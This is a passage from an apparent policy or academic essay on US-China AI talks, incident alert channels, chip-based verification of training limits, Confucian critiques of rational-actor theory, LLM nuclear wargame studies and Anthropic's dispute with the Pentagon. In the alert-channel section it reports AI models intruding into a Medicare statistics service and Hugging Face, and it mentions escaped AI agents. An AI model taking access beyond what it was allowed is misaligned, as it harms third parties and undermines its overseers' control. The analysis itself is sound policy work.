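China's foreign ministry also announced that the two armed forces would sign a memorandum on crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Neither government has said whether it would handle an accident with an AI weapon through the military arrangement or the AI channel.

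Washington quickly set limits on the dialogue. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that it must not "drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). He wants to keep the dialogue free of multilateral plans like China's, which include its new AI cooperation organisation.

### The exchange due in November

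On 10 November Bessent said Trump's next meeting with Xi, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the dialogue would cover testing methods and create the alert channel. According to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), from the Chinese broadcaster Phoenix (凤凰网), described the channel as something Washington still hoped to build, so it was probably not working seven weeks after the summit.

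Trump and Xi met on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), mentions no such agreement. It reports that Xi called on the two countries to communicate more, prevent AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. It also says the two sides will write an action plan for their relationship, but doesn't say whether the plan will cover AI.

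It is unclear whether the promised exchange took place. The presidents' own conversation may count as that exchange, and by the American account it produced one principle about military AI. Neither Bessent's interview nor the Chinese account mentions a separate session of the dialogue, an exchange of testing methods or progress on the channel. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

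The military principle is also vague. Bessent spoke first of "any" military decision and then of "major military actions". A warship's defences may have to fire at an incoming missile before an officer can react, which would break the broader rule but perhaps not the narrower one.

The word "involved" is no clearer. At the rate Cai reports for Project Maven, 80 targets an hour, one officer approving every target would have 45 seconds for each. The officer would be involved, but might do little more than press a button. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the understanding would work. The Lima statement covered much less, but both governments published it and it concerned a single, well-defined decision.

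### What triggers an alert and who answers it

Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements left out what counts as a reportable incident, who would staff the channel and what should happen after an alert. Neither account of the meeting included these details.

Recent accidents show why the rules for reporting AI incidents matter. EconoTimes reports that in June 2026, during an internal exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached individual patients' records. Roytburg adds that OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face during the summer. The American and Chinese governments have not said publicly whether Washington would have to report a similar intrusion into a server at China's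 health ministry, how serious the intrusion would have to be, or whether the report could wait until OpenAI had finished investigating. If Chinese engineers noticed the intrusion first, they might reasonably take it for American espionage.

EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche, who warns of this kind of mistake and points to Cold War crisis contacts as a precedent. The closest precedent is probably a 1971 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation that could create a risk of nuclear war. Officials therefore had a fairly clear trigger for notification. AI has no equivalent trigger, because an escaped AI agent may look like an ordinary hacker.

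An alert also has to be believable. Suppose half of the serious AI intrusions from a rival country are accidents, and its government sends an honest alert after 90% of them but also falsely claims an accident after 30% of its deliberate attacks. Of every 100 intrusions, 45 would bring an honest alert and 15 a false one, so an alert would mean an accident 75% of the time. If the government lied after 90% of its attacks, an alert would mean an accident only 50% of the time, the same likelihood the receiver would have assumed before the alert.

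A message is harder to fake if it includes evidence the receiver can check, such as when the model escaped, the addresses it used and the commands it ran. But the same records may reveal how the model works or which weaknesses it found. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with technical information that isn't sensitive, though EconoTimes reports that he expects distrust to make even this difficult. Kelly and colleagues want regular contact before a crisis, which would at least give each side some experience of how honest the other is.

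A channel is also useless if one side doesn't answer, as happened in February 2023, when China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. The people at each end of an AI channel would need enough technical knowledge to understand an intrusion and enough authority to stop a military response. So far, a treasury secretary and a vice premier responsible for trade have publicly represented the two sides in the talks. They can reach their presidents but don't run the computer networks or the armed forces.

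In 2026, American AI models found cryptographic weaknesses that the United States shared with Britain but apparently not with China. The channel may not cover these discoveries because they aren't accidents. Yet a rival would probably want to hear about them more than about most accidents.

### How well Qi's theory explains the talks

Qi can fairly claim to have anticipated the channel. He listed a Cold War-style hotline and notices of AI emergencies among the ideas that scholars and officials were discussing, and placed them under regulation and prevention (p. 71). The nuclear statement can't count as a successful prediction, because Qi used it as an example of regulation and prevention. The channel is a better test because it came after the article.

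The agreement passes the test only in part. The dangers are great enough, but many of the incidents are hard to identify, which is why a channel is needed. In the table, a severe, hard-to-identify risk would fall under racing and confrontation. Qi allows that relations can move towards prevention as people learn to identify a risk (p. 78), but here the governments agreed to cooperate first and still don't know how they will identify an incident. The agreement is easier to explain by how little it demands of governments, since one that doesn't want to report something can stay silent.

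The theory fits chip policy better. Washington treats China's access to advanced chips as a serious danger and restricts it, while Xi asks for cooperation instead of "guarding". This matches the unequal willingness to cooperate that Qi describes, although China's need for chips would explain Xi's request just as well. Still, the relationship clearly fits more than one of Qi's types at once, since the American rule on rented chips took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

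### Verifying a stronger agreement

Governments don't need inspectors for an agreement if breaking it would gain them little. A limit on training powerful models is different, because a country that cheated might gain a large lead. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told the UN Security Council in September that governments should start with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify each other's commitments, and only then create a global alert system. The United States and China have started with alerts, his last step, which require the least trust.

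In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control inspectors must see enough to catch cheating, but that the same access may show them how to defeat the country they are inspecting. This problem is severe for AI because anyone who copies a model's parameters has the model.

Petrie, Aarne, Ammann and Dalrymple's *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes to have the chips do the checking. Each AI chip would come with a second, simpler processor inside a casing that protects it from tampering. A limit on training could work like this:

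1. The two governments agree on a limit and on what a developer must do to exceed it, such as passing certain safety tests.
2. The guarantee processor measures how its chip is being used, and processors across a data centre combine their records.
3. If a training run reaches the limit without permission, the processors stop it or report it.
4. The other government receives a cryptographically signed statement that the developer kept to the rule, but not the code, data or model.

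Suppose the limit were 10^26 calculations, the level at which Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report a model. An H100 can do about 10^15 calculations a second, and a large training run might use 40% of that. Huawei's Horinger data centre, with the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, would need 10^26 ÷ (81,000 × 4 × 10^14) seconds, or about 36 days. Colossus 2, which has about fourteen times as much computing power, would need two and a half days. Annual inspections would come far too late, so a continuous check has a clear advantage.

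Inspectors would still have to check that the chips were genuine and that nobody had opened the casings. They could do this by random sampling. If a secret training run used 2,000 altered chips out of a million, inspectors would need to examine about 1,500, a manageable number, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one, because 1 − 0.998^1,500 is roughly 0.95. A run on 2,000 chips can produce a very good model, since DeepSeek trained V3 on about that many.

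Sampling won't detect a run on 2,000 chips that inspectors don't know about. The high and low ends of Epoch AI's estimate for Horinger alone differ by about 105,000 H100-equivalents, more than fifty times the size of such a run. Verification would therefore also require a register of chips from the factory onwards, including smuggled ones. Millions of chips already in use have no guarantee processor. Governments would have to add some other device to them, watch them closely or wait until they wore out.

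None of these measures would verify compliance with the understanding on military AI. A programmer can change a weapon's setting from requiring an officer's approval to firing without it, and limits on computation would not reveal the change. Inspectors could watch an exercise, but the armed forces might use a different setting in a war.

### Why each side might refuse

The Chinese government would probably see an American guarantee processor as a way to spy on Chinese computers or switch them off. Its regulators questioned Nvidia about these risks in July 2025, two months after an American senator proposed mandatory location tracking for exported chips. An open design that Chinese engineers could inspect would help, as would putting the processors in Huawei's chips as well as Nvidia's. But Huawei already can't make enough chips to meet Chinese demand, and adding a component could slow production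 further.

A limit might also preserve the American lead, because the United States has more computing power. Lu Chuanying and Cai Yue would see a rule that held both countries at their current levels as another attempt to "lock in the gap". A register would also show Washington how many chips China has, a number Beijing largely hides, and perhaps which smugglers supplied them.

The United States has more to lose from an equal limit, because its companies could otherwise train larger models than Chinese companies. Bessent told CNBC that a technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. An administration that rejects "global governance" would also find it hard to let Chinese officials examine chips in Tennessee or receive statements about classified projects. OpenAI and Anthropic would worry about their trade secrets even if the verification system was supposed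 to reveal only whether a developer had followed the rule.

Washington would also have good reason to doubt that the casings would withstand tampering in China. Academic researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from SGX, a protected area in Intel's processors, and a government would have more money and time, and could destroy as many chips as it wanted in the attempt. The engineers who built the system would have to convince American intelligence agencies that China couldn't break it, and Chinese agencies that the Americans hadn't left themselves a way in.

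## Whether theory can still assume rational states

According to the American account, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2026 that humans should be involved in military decisions. Neither government explained what a person contributes that a capable machine would lack. Tang Shiqi and Pang Xun of Peking University had proposed an answer in 2025 and used it to criticise their own discipline, arguing that most theories of international relations describe actors that resemble an AI system more than people.

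### How people disappeared from the theory

Tang and Pang identify two habits that seem to contradict each other (p. 10). Scholars strip political actors of feeling, doubt and conscience, leaving only the pursuit of material interests. The official English abstract, *Artificial Intelligence and International Relations* (2025), calls this "dehumanization". Scholars also talk about states as if they were people who grow, want things and fear for their lives. But the habits support each other, because once a "person" in a theory only calculates interests, it is easy to treat a state as one. Tang and Pang call this figure 质点人, a "point-mass person", after the way physicists treat a planet as a single point.

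They argue that the discipline was studying artificial agents long before anyone built one (p. 20). The perfectly rational actor used to be an ideal against which scholars measured real leaders. Even scholars who study emotion and misperception usually treat them as errors that a rational leader would have avoided (p. 22). They say that AI has now made something like this actor real, and that developers have responded by having imperfect humans train it to behave more like a person (p. 11).

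Tang and Pang think the assumption also does harm in practice. If every state wants the same few things, conflict looks unavoidable and compromise looks like giving in to pressure (p. 23). Scholars can end up excusing immoral acts because those acts served the national interest.

### Ren and zhi

Tang and Pang use two Confucian terms to describe what the theories left out. One is *ren* (仁), or benevolence, which means sympathy and care for other people in general. Their example, from the philosopher Mencius, is that anyone who sees a child about to fall into a well feels alarm at once, before thinking of the parents' gratitude or the neighbours' praise (pp. 19–20).

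*Zhi* (智), or wisdom, is the ability to judge what is right at a particular time and place, without a general rule to follow. Confucius called people who keep their word regardless of circumstances stubborn and petty (p. 13). This is nearly the opposite of deterrence theory, in which a leader who doesn't carry out a threat loses credibility. A leader with *zhi* might see that carrying out a threat made last week would be disastrous today. Tang and Pang find a similar idea in Aristotle's "practical wisdom" (p. 14), so they don't present *zhi* as uniquely Chinese.

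Tang and Pang argue that AI imitates both qualities without having either. A medical system can recommend the right treatment and write a kind message, but it does not feel the patient's fear (p. 19). It can also find patterns that no human would notice, yet it takes its goals from its designers and its data. Tang and Pang think free will distinguishes people from AI, because people can reflect on their aims and decide to become better.

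Philosophers disagree about whether a machine could ever feel or choose in this sense, and Tang and Pang are more certain than the evidence allows. Their criticism of the discipline doesn't depend on the answer, because a theory that leaves out sympathy would describe people poorly even if a future machine felt it. Their account is also rather flattering to humans, since pride, revenge and grief for one's own dead are human too and have helped to start many wars.

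### What researchers would do differently

Researchers who followed this advice would begin with particular people, asking who was in a position to refuse an order and what made them refuse. Tang and Pang's main example is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. They give more credit to individuals at sea and in the air who followed their own judgement (p. 27) than to the usual explanations, the balance of power or careful leadership in Washington and Moscow. The best-known of these individuals is probably Vasily Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer who, on most accounts, helped persuade a submarine captain not to fire a nuclear torpedo.

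Researchers would also look for uncertainty inside the decision-maker. Most theories treat uncertainty as missing information about the other side. Tang and Pang think leaders may not know what they want until they decide (pp. 17, 28). Diaries and interviews would then matter more, and counts of missiles or chips somewhat less.

A people-centred study of American chip controls would still measure their success by computing power, but also by their effects on researchers, workers and patients.

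Tang and Pang's most useful argument for the study of AI is that people develop judgement by making choices every day and may lose it if machines make those choices for them (p. 30). Armed forces could test this by training two groups of officers, one with an AI adviser and one without, then giving both groups an unfamiliar crisis and no adviser.

### Would new variables be enough?

Many scholars see no need for such a large change. In *AI Technologies and International Relations* (2024), Bode reported that scholars in strategic studies generally add AI to established ideas such as the balance of power and find those ideas adequate. Bode is less confident, noting that these scholars tend to treat technology either as a neutral tool or as a force with its own logic, to which states can only adapt. Both views leave out the people who design the systems and the politics that influence their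 choices.

Joe Burton comes closer to defending the old theories in *Theories of AI and the Necessity of Moving Between Disciplines*. He argues that the security dilemma still helps explain military AI, that liberal theories help explain the new rules and institutions, and that critical theories help explain who gains when people call AI an existential threat. But he wants scholars to refine these theories with help from computer science, linguistics and psychology. His example is data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from. Computer scientists have written a great deal about how to do it, but hardly anyone has studied its political causes and consequences.

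James Fearon's model of preventive war requires leaders to have consistent preferences, but those preferences don't have to be selfish or material. In the earlier worked example, the declining state fought when its cost of war was 0.1 and kept the peace when it was 0.5. A leader who cared about the people who would die might put the cost at 0.5 even if the weapons were the same. The old theory can therefore represent ren as a higher cost of war. To this extent, Tang and Pang's complaint is more about how scholars use rational models than about the models themselves.

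Zhi is harder to add. The model requires a leader's preferences to be known before the crisis begins, and Tang and Pang deny that this is always possible. But their alternative has a serious weakness. If no general standard separates a wise decision from a foolish one, almost any decision can look wise after a crisis that ends well. They don't say how a researcher could identify zhi beforehand, so for now zhi is more useful for explaining past crises than for predicting new ones.

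### Language models in simulated crises

Experiments with language models can test the claim that AI is a real example of the rational actor assumed in theory. The first well-known study, by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues in 2024, put five models in charge of imaginary countries. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five escalated at first, but peaceful actions were more common than violent ones and nuclear attacks were rare.

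Three studies from 2026 are larger or use newer models. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) had models lead two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked models multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) used a simple security dilemma in which each player could only attack or do nothing.

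| Study | Models | Runs | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payne | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash | 21 games with 329 turns | Battlefield nuclear weapons used in 95% of games; threats of all-out nuclear attack in 76% |
| Jensen and colleagues | Eight from American and Chinese developers | 380,560 answers, about half on crises | Nuclear use in under 2% of crisis answers; nuclear threats in 8–22%, depending on the model |
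| Chupilkin | GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet, Gemini | 320 games | War in 65% of basic games |

The 95% figure is due in large part to the rules of Payne's game. On each turn both sides choose an action at the same time, and the more violent side gains territory roughly in proportion to the gap between them on the scale of violence. One more step up the scale therefore leaves a side with about the same amount of extra territory, whatever the opponent does. A large enough lead in territory wins the game.

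Some rules discourage escalation. Fighting wears down both armies, nuclear actions carry a 5–15% risk of accidental escalation, and neither side wins if both choose all-out nuclear war. Still, there is good reason to escalate in order to win, because the milder side loses ground. This makes it less surprising that the models never chose any of the eight available concessions in more than 650 decisions, a result Payne finds alarming.

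The effect of deadlines is more informative, because the scoring rules stayed the same. Against other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four games without a deadline and typically escalated no further than nuclear posturing. With a deadline, it won six of eight and typically peaked close to a final nuclear warning. The scenarios differed in other ways too, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. Two GPT-5.2 attacks became all-out nuclear war, but only because the game's accident rule escalated them. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately.

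GPT-5.2 almost never chose to use nuclear weapons in Jensen and colleagues' study, but it used them in 64% of its games in Payne's tournament. Part of the difference is that a game gives a model many chances to use them. If it did so in 2% of decisions, and each decision were independent, it would use them at least once in about 28% of 16-turn games (1 − 0.98^16). The rest of the difference probably comes from the tournament's rules and deadlines, and from an opponent that was also escalating.

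Other researchers have found less aggressive AI behavior. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, expected their AI players to go to war over a disputed border, but at first the two nuclear-armed states went several turns without war. Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, compared six models' choices with people's in four crisis scenarios. The choices were similar at first and then diverged, and the models' explanations were mostly about stability and cooperation.

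### Are the models rational?

A rational adviser should give the same recommendation when asked the same question again. Jensen and colleagues put every question to each model five times, and on crisis questions all five answers agreed only 43% of the time. On 24% of those questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Nothing in the study suggests that the models were choosing at random on purpose, as game theory sometimes advises players to do.

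The models also threatened or used nuclear weapons in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. The difference could be rational, since the two countries have different strategies and weaknesses.

An answer that changes with the language is harder to defend. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a game in which the model advises the only country with nuclear weapons, on the last turn, when no one can retaliate. The researchers designed it so that launching is always the best move. According to Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended the strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Refusing to destroy a defenceless country looks like ren, or benevolence, but a person's benevolence doesn't usually depend on the language they are using. Tang and Pang would have good grounds to call the models'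 restraint imitation.

The models look like better strategists in Chupilkin's game. When they knew the game would last exactly ten rounds, every game ended in war, and 60 of the 80 wars began in the first round. Several models justified attacking with backward induction, a textbook method that starts from the last move. By this reasoning, both players should attack in round ten because there is no future to protect, so they should also attack in round nine, and so on back to the first round.

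The first step is sound, but the second doesn't follow here, because an attack ends the game. Suppose attacking a peaceful opponent is worth 4 points, a peaceful round 3 and a mutual attack 2, and points add up over the rounds. From round nine on, a player who attacks a peaceful opponent immediately gets 4 points, while one who waits and fights in round ten gets 3 + 2 = 5. The prompt ranked the outcomes without giving numbers, so the models had no basis for concluding that attacking early was better. They seem to have applied the familiar proof for a slightly different game.

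These results don't support Tang and Pang's claim that AI has brought the rational actor to life. Language models seem to draw on the standard books on strategy, but inconsistently. They also differ from one another. Across all of Chupilkin's conditions, 96% of GPT-5's games ended in war, compared with 33% of Claude Sonnet's.

### What the games can show about governments

The models were trained on so much strategic theory that their behaviour is poor evidence for it. Payne reports strong support for power transition theory because the models repeatedly referred to windows of opportunity. But the instructions in those scenarios said that the opportunity might not come again, and the models repeated the phrase. This example supports Payne's argument that simulations need checking against known patterns of human behaviour.

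An article in War on the Rocks (2026), a website about defence, calls games played entirely by models a "category error" because wargames exist to study how people think. Chupilkin likewise says that the results don't directly generalise to states. Unlike a model, a president in a real crisis may have slept badly, may know some of the people who would die, and has to persuade generals and allies. In a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues, models facing a crisis between the United States and China could be more aggressive than human experts. Neither Payne nor Jensen's team gave people the test they gave the models.

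The games are much better evidence about the advice officials might receive. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will keep control over nuclear use, so a model's influence would come mainly through its analysis. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat in one run out of five. An official who asks once has a 20% chance of seeing that recommendation, but one who asks five times has a 67% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.8^5). An official who already wanted to make the threat could keep asking until the model recommended it.

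Existing theory can handle this kind of problem. In 1971 Graham Allison explained the Cuban missile crisis partly by organisational routines and bargaining among officials. An AI adviser would add another participant to the bargaining, an unusual one that may give a different answer when someone repeats the question. Its behaviour would also depend on the company that built it.

### AI companies as political actors

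Cai Cuihong counts technology companies among the actors that governments don't fully control. Bode describes two ways these companies influence the rules for AI. Governments invite them to summits and advisory boards as experts, which gives their views an advantage over other kinds of knowledge. Companies also set rules without being asked, because when states haven't agreed on how to use a technology, the people who design and operate it decide in practice.

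Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026 tested how effective such rules are. Anthropic supplied its Claude models under a contract worth up to 200 million dollars. *Did Kenneth Payne's nuclear AI study fuel a credibility crisis for Anthropic?*, a timeline published on Substack, dates the start of negotiations to December 2025. Anthropic accepted use of its models for missile and cyber defence, but the Pentagon wanted "all lawful use". The timeline also reports that American forces used Claude, through Palantir's software, in the January operation that captured Venezuela's president.

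Anthropic refused to allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets without human control. Dario Amodei argued that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons, which is consistent with Jensen and colleagues' later results. Pentagon officials replied that they planned neither use, but that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces could carry out. Their argument has some merit, because voters can remove a president but not the head of a private company.

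On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers that a foreign enemy might exploit. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge in California blocked the measures in March. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while the case continued.

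The company's refusal shows that it was not only an instrument of the state, but the Pentagon could still get advanced AI because a competitor was ready to supply it. A company's leverage over its government depends on how much worse the next-best model is, and in early 2026 the leading American models were close in quality. If every leading developer had refused the same uses, the Pentagon would have had a much harder choice.

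The refusal may still have influenced the terms. OpenAI said that its agreement also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. If that is accurate, the two governments' later understanding on military AI was vaguer than the conditions companies had sought from the Pentagon, which supports Bode's point about who makes the rules.

Companies don't always hold to such positions. Google decided not to renew its work on Project Maven in 2018 after its employees protested, but in 2025 it dropped its promise not to develop AI for weapons. Relations between companies and governments can also improve quickly when their interests coincide. Anthropic had sued the government, but by December 2026 it was consulting officials about what to disclose about the new cryptographic weaknesses.

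Chinese companies have less room to refuse in public. A 2017 law requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work, and no Chinese AI company has openly fought the armed forces over how they may use its models. Quiet resistance is easier, and many Chinese developers kept buying Nvidia's chips for as long as they could, although Beijing wanted them to use domestic ones.

The American government also has stronger powers than those it used against Anthropic. During the dispute, Pentagon officials threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president make companies put government orders first. It is unclear whether the law could force a company to change its model's safeguards. A president would have the strongest reason to try using it that way during a war.
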